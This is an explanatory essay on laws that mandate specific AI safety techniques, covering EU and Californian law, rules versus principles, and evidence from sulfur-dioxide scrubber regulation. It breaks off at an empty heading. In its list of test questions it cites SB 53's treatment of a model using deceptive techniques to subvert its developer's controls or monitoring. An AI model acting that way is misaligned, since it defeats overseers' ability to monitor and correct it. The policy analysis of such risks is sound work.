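# Laws that prescribe particular AI safety techniques: judging whether the technique works and keeping the law open to better ones

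## What a technique-specific mandate is and where AI law contains one

A technique-specific mandate is a legal duty to use a named method or device, whatever result it gives. Safety regulators have long imposed such duties, such as telling a plant which type of valve to install or a pipeline company which grade of steel to buy. Some laws and bills on artificial intelligence (AI) now require companies to watermark AI-generated content, let a person overrule a system, test their own models by attacking them, protect the files that hold a model, or keep a way to switch it off. People who draft such rules, vote on them or have to comply with them need to know whether the named technique works and whether the law will allow a better one later.

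### One danger, three kinds of duty

Suppose a legislature wants fewer people to die in car crashes. A technique-specific mandate would require carmakers to fit a seat belt at every seat, and an inspector could check compliance by looking. A performance standard would require a measured result by any method. For example, when a car hits a barrier at a set speed, the forces on a test dummy inside must stay low enough for a person to survive. The maker could pass with a belt, an airbag or a device nobody has invented yet. A process requirement would make the maker follow a procedure without requiring a particular result. The maker would have to study how its cars injure people, choose countermeasures, record its choices and revisit them at intervals. Liability, unlike these three, prescribes nothing beforehand and makes the maker pay once a crash has injured someone.

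Lawyers and regulators use other names for these duties, and the names overlap. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter in an American study of safety rules for hazardous industries, sorts regulations by whether they command a means or an end, and by whether they address one cause of harm or the whole problem. The Transportation Research Board uses "performance-based" for rules that set a goal and let firms choose how to meet it, but the National Academies found that some professionals also use the term for required management programs. Scholars usually call the process requirement "management-based regulation". Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* defines this as regulation that directs organizations to plan toward a public goal while leaving them flexibility in how they reach it.

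Each form has its own weakness. According to the National Academies, a rule that specifies the means gives clear instructions and is easy to check, but it targets the harm the legislature is worried about less directly. A performance standard targets the harm more directly, but measuring the result can be costly or unreliable. A process requirement suits dangers that nobody can measure directly, provided the agency has staff who can judge each firm's plan. Liability applies to the harm itself, but firms may underestimate the chance of an accident, and bankruptcy limits what they can pay.

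Real statutes mix the forms. A rule may require protective equipment (a means) that has passed a fire test (an end). The wording can also make means and ends hard to tell apart. In a 1988 passage quoted by the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, a US court observed that a rule requiring drivers to be able to see in the dark differs little from a rule requiring cars to have lights. It is therefore safer to classify a law clause by clause than by its title.

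### The AI vocabulary

A modern AI model consists largely of numbers, often billions of them, called the model weights. The developer sets these numbers through training, in which computers adjust them using vast quantities of data. A language model, for instance, learns by predicting missing words in a text. Inference is the use of the finished model, in which a computer applies the weights to a user's request to calculate an answer.

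A model's weights are a file that can be copied, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's permission. They can also retrain it for new purposes, and Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that this takes no knowledge of how the original developer built it. Some developers keep their models closed, holding the weights on their own servers and selling access, so they can monitor use, filter requests and cut users off. Others publish the weights, and they can't recall or switch off the copies of these open-weight models. A rule that a company can quickly comply with for a closed model may therefore be impossible to comply with for an open-weight one.

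A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. Each law sets its own threshold, so a company can be a frontier developer under one law but not another. In European law, a high-risk AI system is one that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products or is used in a listed sensitive field such as hiring, policing or critical infrastructure.

### The five families of AI mandate

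Watermarking puts a signal that a detector can find into AI-generated text, images, sound or video, and is intended to keep people from being fooled by synthetic material. Human oversight lets a person understand, overrule or stop a system in use, so that its mistakes do not lead directly to a refused loan or a wrong diagnosis. In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system fail or do harm, so that the developer finds dangerous behavior before release rather than outsiders finding it afterward. Weight security covers the controls that keep thieves and hostile states from copying a model's weights and running it without the developer's safeguards. Full shutdown is the ability to stop all operation of a model that its developer controls, including training and derived versions, to keep a model that has begun to do damage from continuing.

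Some of these families are closer to process requirements than others. A watermark is a device, roughly as a seat belt is. Red-teaming is a procedure, and Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, list it with auditing, monitoring and documentation among the management practices that a regulator could require of AI firms. A clause that names red-teaming is still technique-specific if a developer who found hazards with a better kind of test instead would be in breach. The National Academies note that process requirements generally let firms choose their own safety measures but don't let them substitute another activity for the required planning.

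### How European law turns a duty into a technique

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 states many of its safety duties in general terms and leaves much of the technical detail to later documents. Only part of it applies so far. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the law takes full effect. Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, but leaves most of the design open.

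The European Commission, the EU's executive, then issues guidelines on how it interprets an article. These guidelines are not binding, but national authorities will probably treat the ones on high-risk classification as their benchmark, according to one law-firm note, Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026).

Much of the technical detail comes in harmonised standards. The Commission requests them from the European standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, whose committees draft the text. As the Commission explained to the European Ombudsman, it reviews the finished standard and, if the review is favorable, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes the same substantive check for AI. Under Article 40 of the Act, as the Commission restated it in its request for AI standards, once the reference is published,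 a high-risk system that conforms to the standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. This is called a presumption of conformity. A provider may comply in another way, but it must then prove conformity without the presumption. How far a method in a standard becomes compulsory in practice depends on how hard it is to comply another way.

The first such standard for the AI Act arrived in 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a quality management standard that covers governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle and mainly targets Article 17 of the Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, it applies from 14 October 2026, after the Commission cited it. It is closer to a process requirement than to a mandate for any single technique. Standards closer to engineering are still in draft. CEN-CENELEC's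 *prEN 18282*, on cybersecurity, is planned for publication in January 2027. It gives criteria for deciding whether a chosen solution adequately meets a security objective, but leaves the choice of solution open. The logging standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, is planned for May 2027.

The work on standards has run late. The Commission made its first request in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, then moved the deadline to August 2026, according to a presentation that the Council of the EU published. In July 2026 Parliament and Council adopted an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives the wait for standards as a reason, and the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) likewise links the late standards to a heavier compliance burden than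 legislators had expected. A general duty that names no technique therefore proved hard to bring into force. This route is also less open, because committees outside any parliament write the text that companies will follow. The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed the Commission on this problem on 27 November 2026, as the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports.

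The other route is a code of practice, a voluntary document that signatories may use to show compliance. The best-known code covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) shows how specific a duty can become through a code. The Act obliges providers of the most powerful models to manage systemic risk. Commitment 8 of the code turns part of that duty into a commitment about who in the company is responsible. Measure 8.1 then splits the responsibility into four roles (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance), and the Commission's report adds a detailed checklist for implementing the measure. A&O Shearman (2026) explains that, since the 2026 amendment, the Commission facilitates the codes and assesses whether they are adequate,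 and further common rules follow only if a code is inadequate.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act, Commission guidelines and a voluntary code cover the marking of AI-generated content, but there is no accompanying standard. The law firm COBALT sets out the three documents side by side.

### How American law does it

The United States has no equivalent of the presumption of conformity for AI. Congress can write a technique into a statute, or it can set a goal and leave the method to an agency. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, a survey of bills as of mid-September 2026, describes an example of each. One bill would require developers of advanced AI to maintain methods for suspending or shutting down their systems. Another, not yet introduced at that point, would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal technical agency,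 to develop ways to discover and control AI agents.

An agency authorized by Congress can issue binding rules, and the National Academies note that a single rule may contain many commands of different types. *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the legal research institute LawAI, gives an AI example that remained a proposal. In 2024 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau proposed requiring cloud companies and their clients to report on frontier AI development, including the results of mandatory red-teaming tests. Presidents can also direct agencies by executive order, but a successor can cancel the order, as Donald Trump did with Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI.

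Much of the binding law comes from the states. LawAI counts over 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, almost 150 of which became law. California's AI Transparency Act requires developers of generative models to enable watermarking. The frontier-developer laws of California and New York are mostly process requirements, chiefly requiring companies to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. When a state statute names a technique, the legislature has to amend the statute to replace the technique, unless the text lets an agency or the company depart from it.

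### Two ways for a legislator to be wrong

A legislator can require a method that does not work, or one that works today and is obsolete in three years. Companies then spend money on the method, the public believes it is protected, and engineers have a legal reason to keep the old technique. The National Academies observe that a rule naming the means gives industry little flexibility short of waiver or repeal, even when better means become available. Coglianese and Crum think this error is especially likely in AI, because whoever writes a fixed rule must know the right action in advance, and AI developers know more than the regulator and keep changing their products. Their example is a ban on racial variables in AI models. A model can still learn to discriminate from zip codes that correlate with race, and the ban may also stop the developer from finding that out. Wang and colleagues describe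 a related mistake, which is to write a rule with the wrong kind of system in mind. A New Mexico bill would have required disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an output, which makes sense for a credit-scoring model but very little sense for a general-purpose one.

The opposite error is to require nothing while harm occurs. Coglianese and Crum oppose fixed rules as the main strategy but also reject inaction, citing among other cases a woman killed by a self-driving test car in Arizona in 2018. LawAI adds that preventive rules are most valuable where harm is irreversible, and that waiting for harm leaves victims to bear the loss first, when they may lack the money or evidence to recover it. Waiting for a better-designed rule can also amount to requiring nothing. *Regulating Multifunctionality* (2025) argues that performance standards and liability, which usually give firms flexibility,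 are unlikely to suit models with many functions, because regulators would struggle to monitor and enforce them. Wang and colleagues describe a similar technical difficulty, which is that a general-purpose model has no single task, so evaluators have no clear target to measure it against. If nobody can yet write a workable performance test, a required technique has the advantage that an inspector can check for it.

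Coglianese and Crum would avoid the dilemma by using process requirements, and would mandate a specific technique only where the right practice is clear, such as having a chatbot respond to a request for self-harm instructions with a crisis line. They cite declines in toxic air pollution and foodborne illness after planning requirements took effect in other fields, but concede that good results are never guaranteed. Emissions and illnesses can be counted afterwards, while the harms from many AI risks are much harder to count.

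A law can also make both errors at once. A useless mandate leaves the harm in place, and LawAI warns that a rule nobody can meaningfully enforce may be worse than no rule, since it creates an illusion of oversight and burdens only the companies that obey. One error is easier to see than the other. Reporters and legislators can name the people harmed in the absence of a law, but accident statistics don't show a better method that nobody developed because the law had already settled on another.

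## Deciding how specific the rule should be

A law can prescribe safety methods in more or less detail. Including less detail gives the legislature fewer chances to make mistakes, but it also leaves more decisions to the companies the legislature wants to control.

### Five steps from a goal to a number

The least specific clauses state a goal, meaning the outcome that the legislature wants. More specific clauses state a function that a system must have or a procedure that a company must carry out. Clauses that name a technique are more specific still, and the most specific clauses also set a numerical parameter of the technique, such as how strong a signal must be or how many people must check a result. The table gives one real provision for each level. The example of a procedure comes from SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier developers. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025),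 an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text.

| Step | Provision |
|---|---|
| Goal | EU AI Act: providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must mitigate systemic risks |
| Function | EU AI Act, Article 14: people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively |
| Procedure | California's SB 53: a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year |
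| Named technique | California's AI Transparency Act: developers of generative models must enable watermarking |
| Numerical parameter | EU AI Act, Article 14(5): at least two competent people must separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition from street cameras, before anyone acts on it (with exceptions for some police and border uses) |

With each step down, the company has one less decision to make and an inspector has something easier to check. Article 14 appears twice because its clauses fall on different steps. A clause can contain a number without belonging on the last step. SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, but that threshold determines who must comply, not what they must do. The numbers in a performance standard also leave the method open.

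### What favors a rule and what favors a principle

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) explains how a policymaker could decide how specific to make regulation of frontier AI. It contrasts rules, which prescribe or forbid a specific behavior, with principles, which state an aim and leave companies to interpret it. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a principle. For AI, a rule might require developers to adjust their models with a particular training method, while a principle might require only that frontier systems be safe and secure.

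Specific rules are clear and cheap to enforce, but like other requirements to use a particular method, they can quickly become outdated. They also cover some harmless cases, miss some harmful ones, and tempt companies to comply superficially or look for loopholes. Schuett and colleagues cite the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars met emission limits in the laboratory but exceeded them on the road. Those limits were performance standards, so companies can face the same temptation even when a rule doesn't prescribe a device. Principles need updating less often and give companies a reason to look for better safety measures, but they cost more to enforce, leave companies unsure what the law requires of them, and can leave nobody clearly accountable when a measure fails.

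Schuett and colleagues decide how specific a requirement should be by asking how well the risk is understood, whether it is clear which behavior would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and how far companies' interests match the public's. A poorly understood risk, or uncertainty about how to reduce it, is a reason to use a principle. The need for legal certainty is usually a reason to use a rule, although a long list of technical rules can also be hard to follow. Where companies' interests diverge from the public's, the legislature should either write a rule or arrange close supervision of how companies apply the principle.

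Whether the legislature, a regulator or a standards body should write the details depends on which of them has the expertise, how often the text will need to change, how long each takes to change it, and whether a higher body can supervise a lower one. Legislatures usually take longest, but standards bodies that work by consensus can also be slow, as the late European AI standards show. If industry dominates a standards body, Schuett and colleagues would leave more of the detail to the regulator. A regulator can also keep the power to decide whether following a standard counts as compliance, as the European Commission does when it reviews a harmonised standard.

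They applied these questions to nine practices from a list that the British government published before its 2023 AI Safety Summit. The table gives their conclusions, which they hold with substantial uncertainty.

| Practice | How specific for now | Who should supply the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Company policies that tie safety measures to model capabilities | Abstract | Companies, under a regulator's supervision |
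| Model evaluations and red-teaming | Abstract, even in voluntary standards | Companies |
| Reporting on models and sharing information | Quite specific | Regulators |
| Security controls, including for model weights | Middle of the scale | Regulators and standards bodies, with national security experts |
| Channels for reporting vulnerabilities | Specific for ordinary software flaws, looser for flaws peculiar to AI | Regulators for the former, more from standards bodies and companies for the latter |
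| Identifiers of AI-generated material | Rather specific where older standards fit, looser for new problems | Standards bodies, drawing on companies' expertise |
| Research on AI risks | Abstract, except on access for outside researchers | Government institutes for the topics, researchers for the methods |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Quite abstract | Standards bodies for the objectives, companies for the means |
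| Controls and audits of training data | Quite abstract | Standards bodies may recommend practices |

Red-teaming calls for a loose requirement because its methods are immature. Its results depend heavily on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and extra training to get a model to show everything it can do. The best way to do this differs between models, and a developer's own staff know their model best. Weight security calls for a moderately specific requirement. The field is young and much depends on how each company sets up its systems, but national security experts have long experience with state attackers, and by 2024 experts had drafted fairly prescriptive guidelines.

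Schuett and colleagues' conclusion on marking AI-generated content is harder to accept. They favor fairly specific requirements, largely because regulators could adapt existing standards such as that of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group. Yet they also report that watermarks do not consistently survive tampering. The existence of a standard shows that companies can comply with it, but not that compliance would reduce deception. Their own question about which behavior reduces the risk seems to call for more caution here. The nine practices also leave out human oversight of systems in use, and they cover shutdown only as a readiness to withdraw a model quickly.

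Schuett and colleagues recommend that policymakers begin with principles for most duties, have regulators and independent third parties closely supervise how developers apply them, and urgently build up the regulators' own expertise. They expect the rules to become more specific as good practice becomes established. American nuclear regulation instead began with detailed requirements, which did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 and which critics also considered too burdensome. From the 1990s the regulator moved toward principles. Schuett and colleagues point out that AI differs in an important way because its companies know more than the regulators, whereas nuclear regulators started out knowing more than the industry because the US military had developed the technology first.

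The recommendation depends on assumptions that Schuett and colleagues list, including that many safety practices are still new, that developers are best placed to improve them, and that regulators can judge a company's practice more easily than they can prescribe one. They accept that a legislator who rejects one of these assumptions may have good reason to prefer more rules.

### Who enforces a vague duty

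An obvious objection to a duty to be "safe and secure" is that nobody can enforce it, because a prosecutor has to prove a breach, and if the company interprets the duty, the company decides what safety means. Schuett and colleagues concede that regulators find compliance with principles harder to verify, and they assume that market incentives push developers to spend too little on safety. They are unsure whether those incentives are a reason to prefer rules, since a company that cannot be trusted to interpret a principle may also exploit the gaps in a rule.

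Schuett and colleagues answer this objection with supervision. Developers might have to submit a safety case before releasing a system, giving a structured argument and evidence that it is safe enough. Regulators would have the power to investigate and to correct inadequate practices, and some might work permanently in the developers' offices. An expert regulator would make the objection much weaker, because it could overrule the company's reading of the duty. But this assumes that judging a safety practice is much easier than designing one, and Schuett and colleagues do not test that assumption.

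The answer also needs a regulator, which many countries do not yet have. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposed a flexible, principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI in the United Kingdom. The government there had promised to address the gap but had not yet done so. If a legislature enacts the principle first and creates the agency later, the objection holds until the agency exists.

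A specific rule would not necessarily protect the public better in the meantime. Wang and colleagues describe the European Union's rules on genetically modified crops, which targeted plants altered by recombinant DNA technology. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random genetic changes and fell outside the definition. The resulting crops may pose comparable or greater risks. So a legislature without an expert agency has to choose between a broad duty that it can hardly enforce and a specific one that it can enforce but companies can sidestep. It can reduce the damage by specifying what companies must report, to whom and by when, because a reporting duty is easy to check and doesn't lock in any safety method.

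### California's alternative: the developer writes the framework

SB 53 follows roughly this course. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California Enacts SB 53*, 2025). Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI, and reports that Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states.

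The law requires large frontier developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, but the company chooses the approach. The subjects include the thresholds at which it considers a model's capabilities dangerous, the measures it then takes, its use of outside assessors and its protection of unreleased model weights.

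Unlike a law that names a technique, this one lets a company adopt a better method without waiting for the legislature, provided that it publishes any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. The law also partly answers the objection about vague duties, because the company's own text supplies the precise terms that a prosecutor needs. A large developer that breaks its framework, or makes a materially false statement about following it, faces a civil penalty.

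California also collects information it would need to write a more specific rule later. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments by the time they release a new model. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who assess or manage such risks from retaliation when they report serious dangers. Starting in 2027, the office must send the legislature an anonymized annual report on the incidents it has reviewed.

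SB 53 does not require anyone to check whether a company's framework is any good. No agency has to approve it, and none can order a company to lower a threshold or strengthen a safeguard. The company can weaken its own commitments if it publishes a reason. It must describe its approach to using outside assessors, but it does not have to hire any. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law every year, but only to the definitions that determine which models and companies are covered.

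Careful lawyers will also tend to advise companies to promise "appropriate" measures rather than a precise safeguard, because the attorney general can more easily prove that a company broke a precise promise. Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to be subject to it. SB 53 also counts theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer could therefore lose its most capable model to a foreign intelligence service and have no duty under SB 53 to report the theft until someone was killed or injured as a result.

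SB 53 has the loose duty and much of the reporting that Schuett and colleagues recommend, but not the regulator who can find a company's answer inadequate. That makes it a reasonable choice where nobody yet knows the right method, but a poor one where a good method exists and some companies decline to use it.

### When naming a technique is defensible

Wang and colleagues generally want regulators to target the uses and consequences of AI. They accept a technology-specific rule as a last resort if a technology-neutral rule is impractical, if the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and if the rule's benefits outweigh its harms. One example is a requirement that image generators contain filters against sexual images of real people who have not consented. Anyone can produce such images instantly, cheaply and in large numbers, so an order to take them down comes late.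 They admit that users have so far found ways around the filters.

These conditions help a legislator decide whether a technology needs its own rule. A legislator who also names a safety method needs a reason to require that method rather than a measured result. There are four good reasons to do so.

One is that nobody can measure the result directly. This is especially true of catastrophic harms because, as Wang and colleagues note, there are few or no past cases to count.

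Ease of verification is another reason to prescribe a specific technique, especially for an agency with few staff. But it is a weak reason by itself, because an inspector can confirm that a useless device is present as easily as a useful one.

The case for requiring a particular technique is stronger if one is clearly the best available. Most companies would then choose it anyway, so the mandate mainly affects those that would have done less. This reason no longer holds once a serious rival appears, so a legislator who relies on it also needs a way to revisit the requirement.

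Some techniques work only if everyone uses the same one. A social media platform, for example, receives files from many developers' models, and its detector finds only the watermarks it can recognize. It may therefore be worth requiring a common method even if a competing one performs slightly better.

### Five questions and three grades

All four reasons presuppose that the technique does what the legislator expects of it. Five questions test this.

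1. Does it work in controlled tests? Testers use the technique as its designers intended and compare the harm, or a good stand-in for it, with and without the technique.
2. Does it work in the field? Real users are hurried and poorly trained, and real installations have faults. The evidence here is data from ordinary use, such as incident rates before and after companies adopted the technique.
3. Does it work against someone who wants it to fail? That could be a forger, a thief, or a developer looking for the cheapest way to pass. The model itself may also work against the technique. SB 53 counts it as a critical safety incident if a model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring this out, in a way that demonstrably raises catastrophic risk.
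4. Does it carry over to new kinds of system? Schuett and colleagues suggest, for example, that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, could need watermarks designed for them. Wang and colleagues report that newer systems have matched the best models with much less computing power, which undermines rules that use computing power as a sign of danger.
5. Can an inspector verify it? The inspector has to be able to tell that the technique is working as well as that it is there. A certificate that a company carried out a red-teaming exercise, for instance, does not show how hard the testers tried.

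Based on the answers, a technique receives one of three grades for a stated purpose. It is proven if independent tests and field data agree that it reduces the harm, it withstands the opponents involved, it works on the systems the law covers, and an inspector can verify it. It is partly proven if sound evidence supports it under some of these conditions but is missing or unfavorable for others. For example, it might protect against careless users but fail against determined attackers. It is unproven if evidence that it reduces harm is absent, contradictory, or only from people with a stake in the technique. An unproven technique may still turn out to work, so this grade is a reason to withhold a mandate but not to stop research.

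The purpose matters because the same technique can be graded differently for different uses. A mark showing where an image came from could be proven for informing honest users but unproven against a forger who removes it.

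## Estimating whether a mandate will slow better methods: the evidence from pollution control

Writing even a proven technique into law may be a mistake if the law then discourages people from improving on it. The result is lock-in, where a method persists despite a better alternative because rules, contracts and investment have formed around it. Pollution control offers better data on this than most fields because governments have required control equipment for more than fifty years, inspectors can measure what leaves a chimney, and patent offices keep dated records of what inventors were working on.

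### How best-available-technology rules work

To write a best-available-technology rule, the regulator studies the equipment companies already use, decides which is the best that the industry can afford, and works out how much a plant would emit with it. That figure usually becomes the legal limit, and a plant may in principle meet it in another way. The rule is formally a performance standard, but if only one device can reach the limit, it works like a technique-specific mandate.

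American rules on sulfur dioxide, an irritant gas from coal-burning power plants that also causes acid rain, show how a limit on emissions can become a requirement to use one technique. The Clean Air Act of 1970 told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set national limits for new plants, based on the best technology that had been "adequately demonstrated". The 1971 rule allowed a new plant 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million British thermal units of fuel burned. As Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005) explain in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, a utility could comply by buying low-sulfur coal, cleaning the coal, or fitting a scrubber, which passes the exhaust through a material such as limestone that absorbs the gas. Congress then called for a percentage reduction, and the 1979 rule required most new coal plants to remove 90 percent of the sulfur dioxide from their exhaust,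 or 70 percent if their emissions were very low. Buying cleaner coal was no longer enough, so nearly every new plant needed a scrubber.

Individual permits add further requirements, which *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (Popp 2001, published in a journal in 2003) describes. A company that builds a large plant where the air is clean must show that it will use the "best available control technology". States decide case by case what that is, weighing energy, environmental and economic effects. Under the EPA's early guidelines, an applicant in a region of high unemployment could rule out a stricter device because it would lead to job losses. In 1987 the EPA told applicants to start from the most stringent control available and to move down the list only after showing that it was technically or economically infeasible. Where the air fails the national standards, a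 new plant's equipment must control emissions at least as strictly as any in use in any state, and cost matters only if it would stop the plant from operating.

The Clean Water Act of 1972 required industrial dischargers to use the "best practicable" technology by July 1977 and the "best available technology economically achievable" by July 1983. Nearly 15 percent of them missed the 1977 deadline, as did 46 percent of iron and steel plants, according to *Using Regulation to Change the Market for Innovation* (Ashford, Ayers and Stone, 1985).

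The European Union's Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010 covers large installations such as refineries, steelworks and waste incinerators. For each sector, a Commission bureau in Seville collects data from governments, industry and environmental groups and writes a reference document that describes current techniques, what they achieve, and emerging techniques. The Commission then adopts the central part, the best available techniques (BAT) conclusions, as a binding decision that includes the ranges of emissions achieved by plants using the best techniques. National or local authorities write the permits and must normally bring each existing plant into those ranges within four years. They may not prescribe a particular technique when setting limits, and they may allow higher emissions where compliance would cost far more than the environmental benefit is worth.

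### How a rule can freeze practice

Suppose a plant emits 100 units of a pollutant a year and must fit a device that removes 90. An inventor then offers a device that costs the same and removes 97. The plant already complies, so it gains nothing by choosing the new device.

Now suppose the government charges $10 for every unit emitted. With the old device the plant emits 10 units and pays $100 a year. With the new one it emits 3 units and pays $30, so the new device is worth buying even if it costs up to $70 a year more. The inventor can charge for the improvement, and the prospect of that income is a reason to fund research. In general, the plant's yearly gain is the charge per unit times the extra units removed, minus the extra yearly cost of the device. Under the mandate there is no charge on the remaining emissions, so the plant gains nothing by removing more than 90 units.

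A device that removes the same 90 units for less money is worth as much to the plant under the mandate as under the charge. The mandate therefore still gives inventors a reason to make the device cheaper, but not to make it remove more pollution.

A market in emission permits rewards improvement much as a charge does, except that the permit price changes. As better devices spread, fewer companies need to buy permits, so the price falls and the reward shrinks. *Dynamic incentives by environmental policy instruments* (Requate, 2005) surveys mostly theoretical work and concludes that market instruments usually give stronger incentives than fixed rules under competition, and that taxes may do better than permits over the long run if the regulator fails to look ahead.

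Companies may also fear that inventing a better device will lead the regulator to tighten the standard. If the plant in the example shows that it can emit only 3 units, the regulator may demand 3 from the company's next plant and from its competitors' plants. Economists call this the ratchet effect. The American test for polluted areas builds in this effect, since one plant's equipment in one state sets the minimum for new plants in all the others. Popp names the effect but does not test it. It should be a more serious worry where the regulated companies do the inventing themselves, because they would have to buy the equipment needed to meet a tighter limit. A supplier would welcome a tighter limit, because its customers would then need its device.

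Permit writers can keep pollution control practice from changing just by being careful. If someone sues, an official who approved a device that a neighboring state approved the year before can cite that precedent, while an official who approved an unfamiliar device has to defend the engineering. The EPA's database of past permit decisions, which officials and applicants can consult, spreads good equipment quickly but also makes the familiar choice easier. None of the studies described below measures how much difference this makes.

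Legislators usually treat new plants more strictly than old ones because refitting an old plant costs more. This gives owners a reason to keep old plants running. Taylor and colleagues report that the 1979 rule created less demand for scrubbers than expected, because utilities preferred keeping their existing plants to building new ones that would need scrubbers. As a result, a better scrubber has fewer buyers, and the dirtiest plants keep running without scrubbers.

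A mandate also creates groups with an interest in keeping it. The number of American companies selling scrubbers went from one to sixteen during the 1970s, and each of them stood to lose if utilities could comply another way. Coal miners had an interest too. Popp, drawing on a legal handbook, explains the 90 percent requirement as a way to protect jobs in states with high-sulfur coal by making it less attractive for utilities to switch to cleaner coal from elsewhere. Even the regulator can come to have a stake in the device's success. When utilities challenged the 1971 rule in court on the ground that scrubbers were not sufficiently demonstrated, the EPA accelerated its research to prove that wet limestone scrubbers worked. Its spending on sulfur control peaked in 1975. An agency that has to defend one technology in court has little reason to fund research on alternatives.

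### What happened to scrubbers

Popp tested the prediction that a mandate makes devices cheaper but not better. In 1990 Congress repealed the 90 percent requirement and replaced it with tradable permits for sulfur dioxide, which older plants needed from 1995. Utilities could choose their own method and sell the permits they didn't need. Popp compared the share of sulfur dioxide removed by each of 180 scrubbers that came into service at American coal plants between 1973 and 1997.

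| Rule in force when the company installed the scrubber | Scrubbers | Removed less than 90% | Exactly 90% | More than 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 rule (90% removal, with exceptions) | 41 | 16 | 18 | 7 |
| 1990 law (tradable permits) | 26 | 1 | 3 | 22 |

Under the 1979 rule, 16 scrubbers removed less than 90 percent of the sulfur dioxide, and 14 of those belonged to plants that qualified for the 70 percent limit. Under the 1990 law, 19 of the 26 scrubbers removed at least 95 percent.

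Popp then asked whether inventions explained the difference. He counted patents on sulfur control since 1900, weighting each one to reflect how its knowledge spread and then became obsolete, with a peak about four years after the grant. He compared this stock of knowledge with the performance of the scrubbers installed in each year, allowing for the price of low-sulfur coal, the coal each scrubber was designed for, and the regulations that applied. Patents from before 1990 had no detectable effect on removal, but an average one cut running costs by about $4,000 a year per plant, against typical running costs of about $3 million. Patents from the 1990s saved about $6,400 each and also improved removal. By his estimate, one year's patents raised the removal rate of new scrubbers by 0.02 percentage points under the 1979 rule and by 1.58 points under trading.

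Popp tested whether inventors before 1990 had designed better scrubbers that nobody installed. He assumed that patents took about 17 years to have their greatest effect, so that inventions of the late 1970s would affect removal in the 1990s. They still had almost no effect.

His results fit the $70 example closely, but they are weaker evidence of trading's effect than they appear. There is no comparison group, only 26 scrubbers date from the trading era, and the stock of new patents grew steadily through those years, so anything else that raised removal rates at the same time could be mistaken for an effect of the patents. Taylor and colleagues describe one such influence. Most utilities met the 1990 limits by burning cleaner coal at many of their plants and installing a few very effective scrubbers to offset emissions from the rest. A company that relies on a few scrubbers will buy the best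 ones on the market, whether or not inventors have recently improved them.

The number of patents fell after 1990. Popp suggests that the reward for innovation was smaller than expected, because forecasters had predicted that permits would cost $250 to $350 a ton and the price soon approached $100. Railroad deregulation had also made low-sulfur coal from the western states cheap to ship, which gave utilities an alternative to scrubbers. An incentive that keeps rewarding further improvement can still produce few better methods if the price is low.

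Studies of scrubber costs disagree. Bellas (1998), in *Empirical evidence of advances in scrubber technology*, examined scrubbers installed up to 1992 and found no significant sign of technical progress. His data stop before trading began. Popp also points out that Bellas used the passage of time to represent progress, which is a poor measure when research rises and falls from year to year. Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2004) found that wider use of scrubbers predictably reduced the operating costs of existing systems and led to cheaper and more effective new ones. They explain that operators learn by running equipment, and the mandates gave them a lot of equipment to run. Later data show a one-time drop in the cost of buying and running scrubbers under the 1990 law. So the mandate probably produced savings, but there is little evidence that trading led to lasting progress.

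### Building codes and chlorine plants

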